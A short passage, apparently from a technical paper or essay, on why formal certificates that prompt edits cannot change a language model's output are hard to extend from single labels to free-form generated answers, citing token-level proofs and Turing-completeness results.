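A valid certificate of this kind would still cover only the label that wins the vote. For GSM8K, the final number could stay the same while the explanation changed or contained an error. Voting on complete answers wouldn't work well, because a model can word the same answer in so many ways that no single wording is likely to win a majority.

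A verifier could treat each generated token as a label. If it proved that no edit to the prompt changes the first token, then the second, and so on, the whole answer would be fixed. But a hundred-token answer would need a hundred proofs. If each proof succeeded 95% of the time, independently, all of them would succeed for only 0.6% of answers. The guarantee would also be too strict for most purposes, since it would fail whenever an edit made the model choose a different wording with the same meaning.

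Generated text also brings back the problem of unlimited length, because the model reads its own output as it writes. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves that softmax Transformers with relative position encodings can carry out any computation if they can write out intermediate steps. Therefore, no algorithm can decide, for every such model and prompt, whether the model will ever reach a particular answer. Limiting the number of generated tokens makes the question decidable, but the number of possible answers grows exponentially with that limit.
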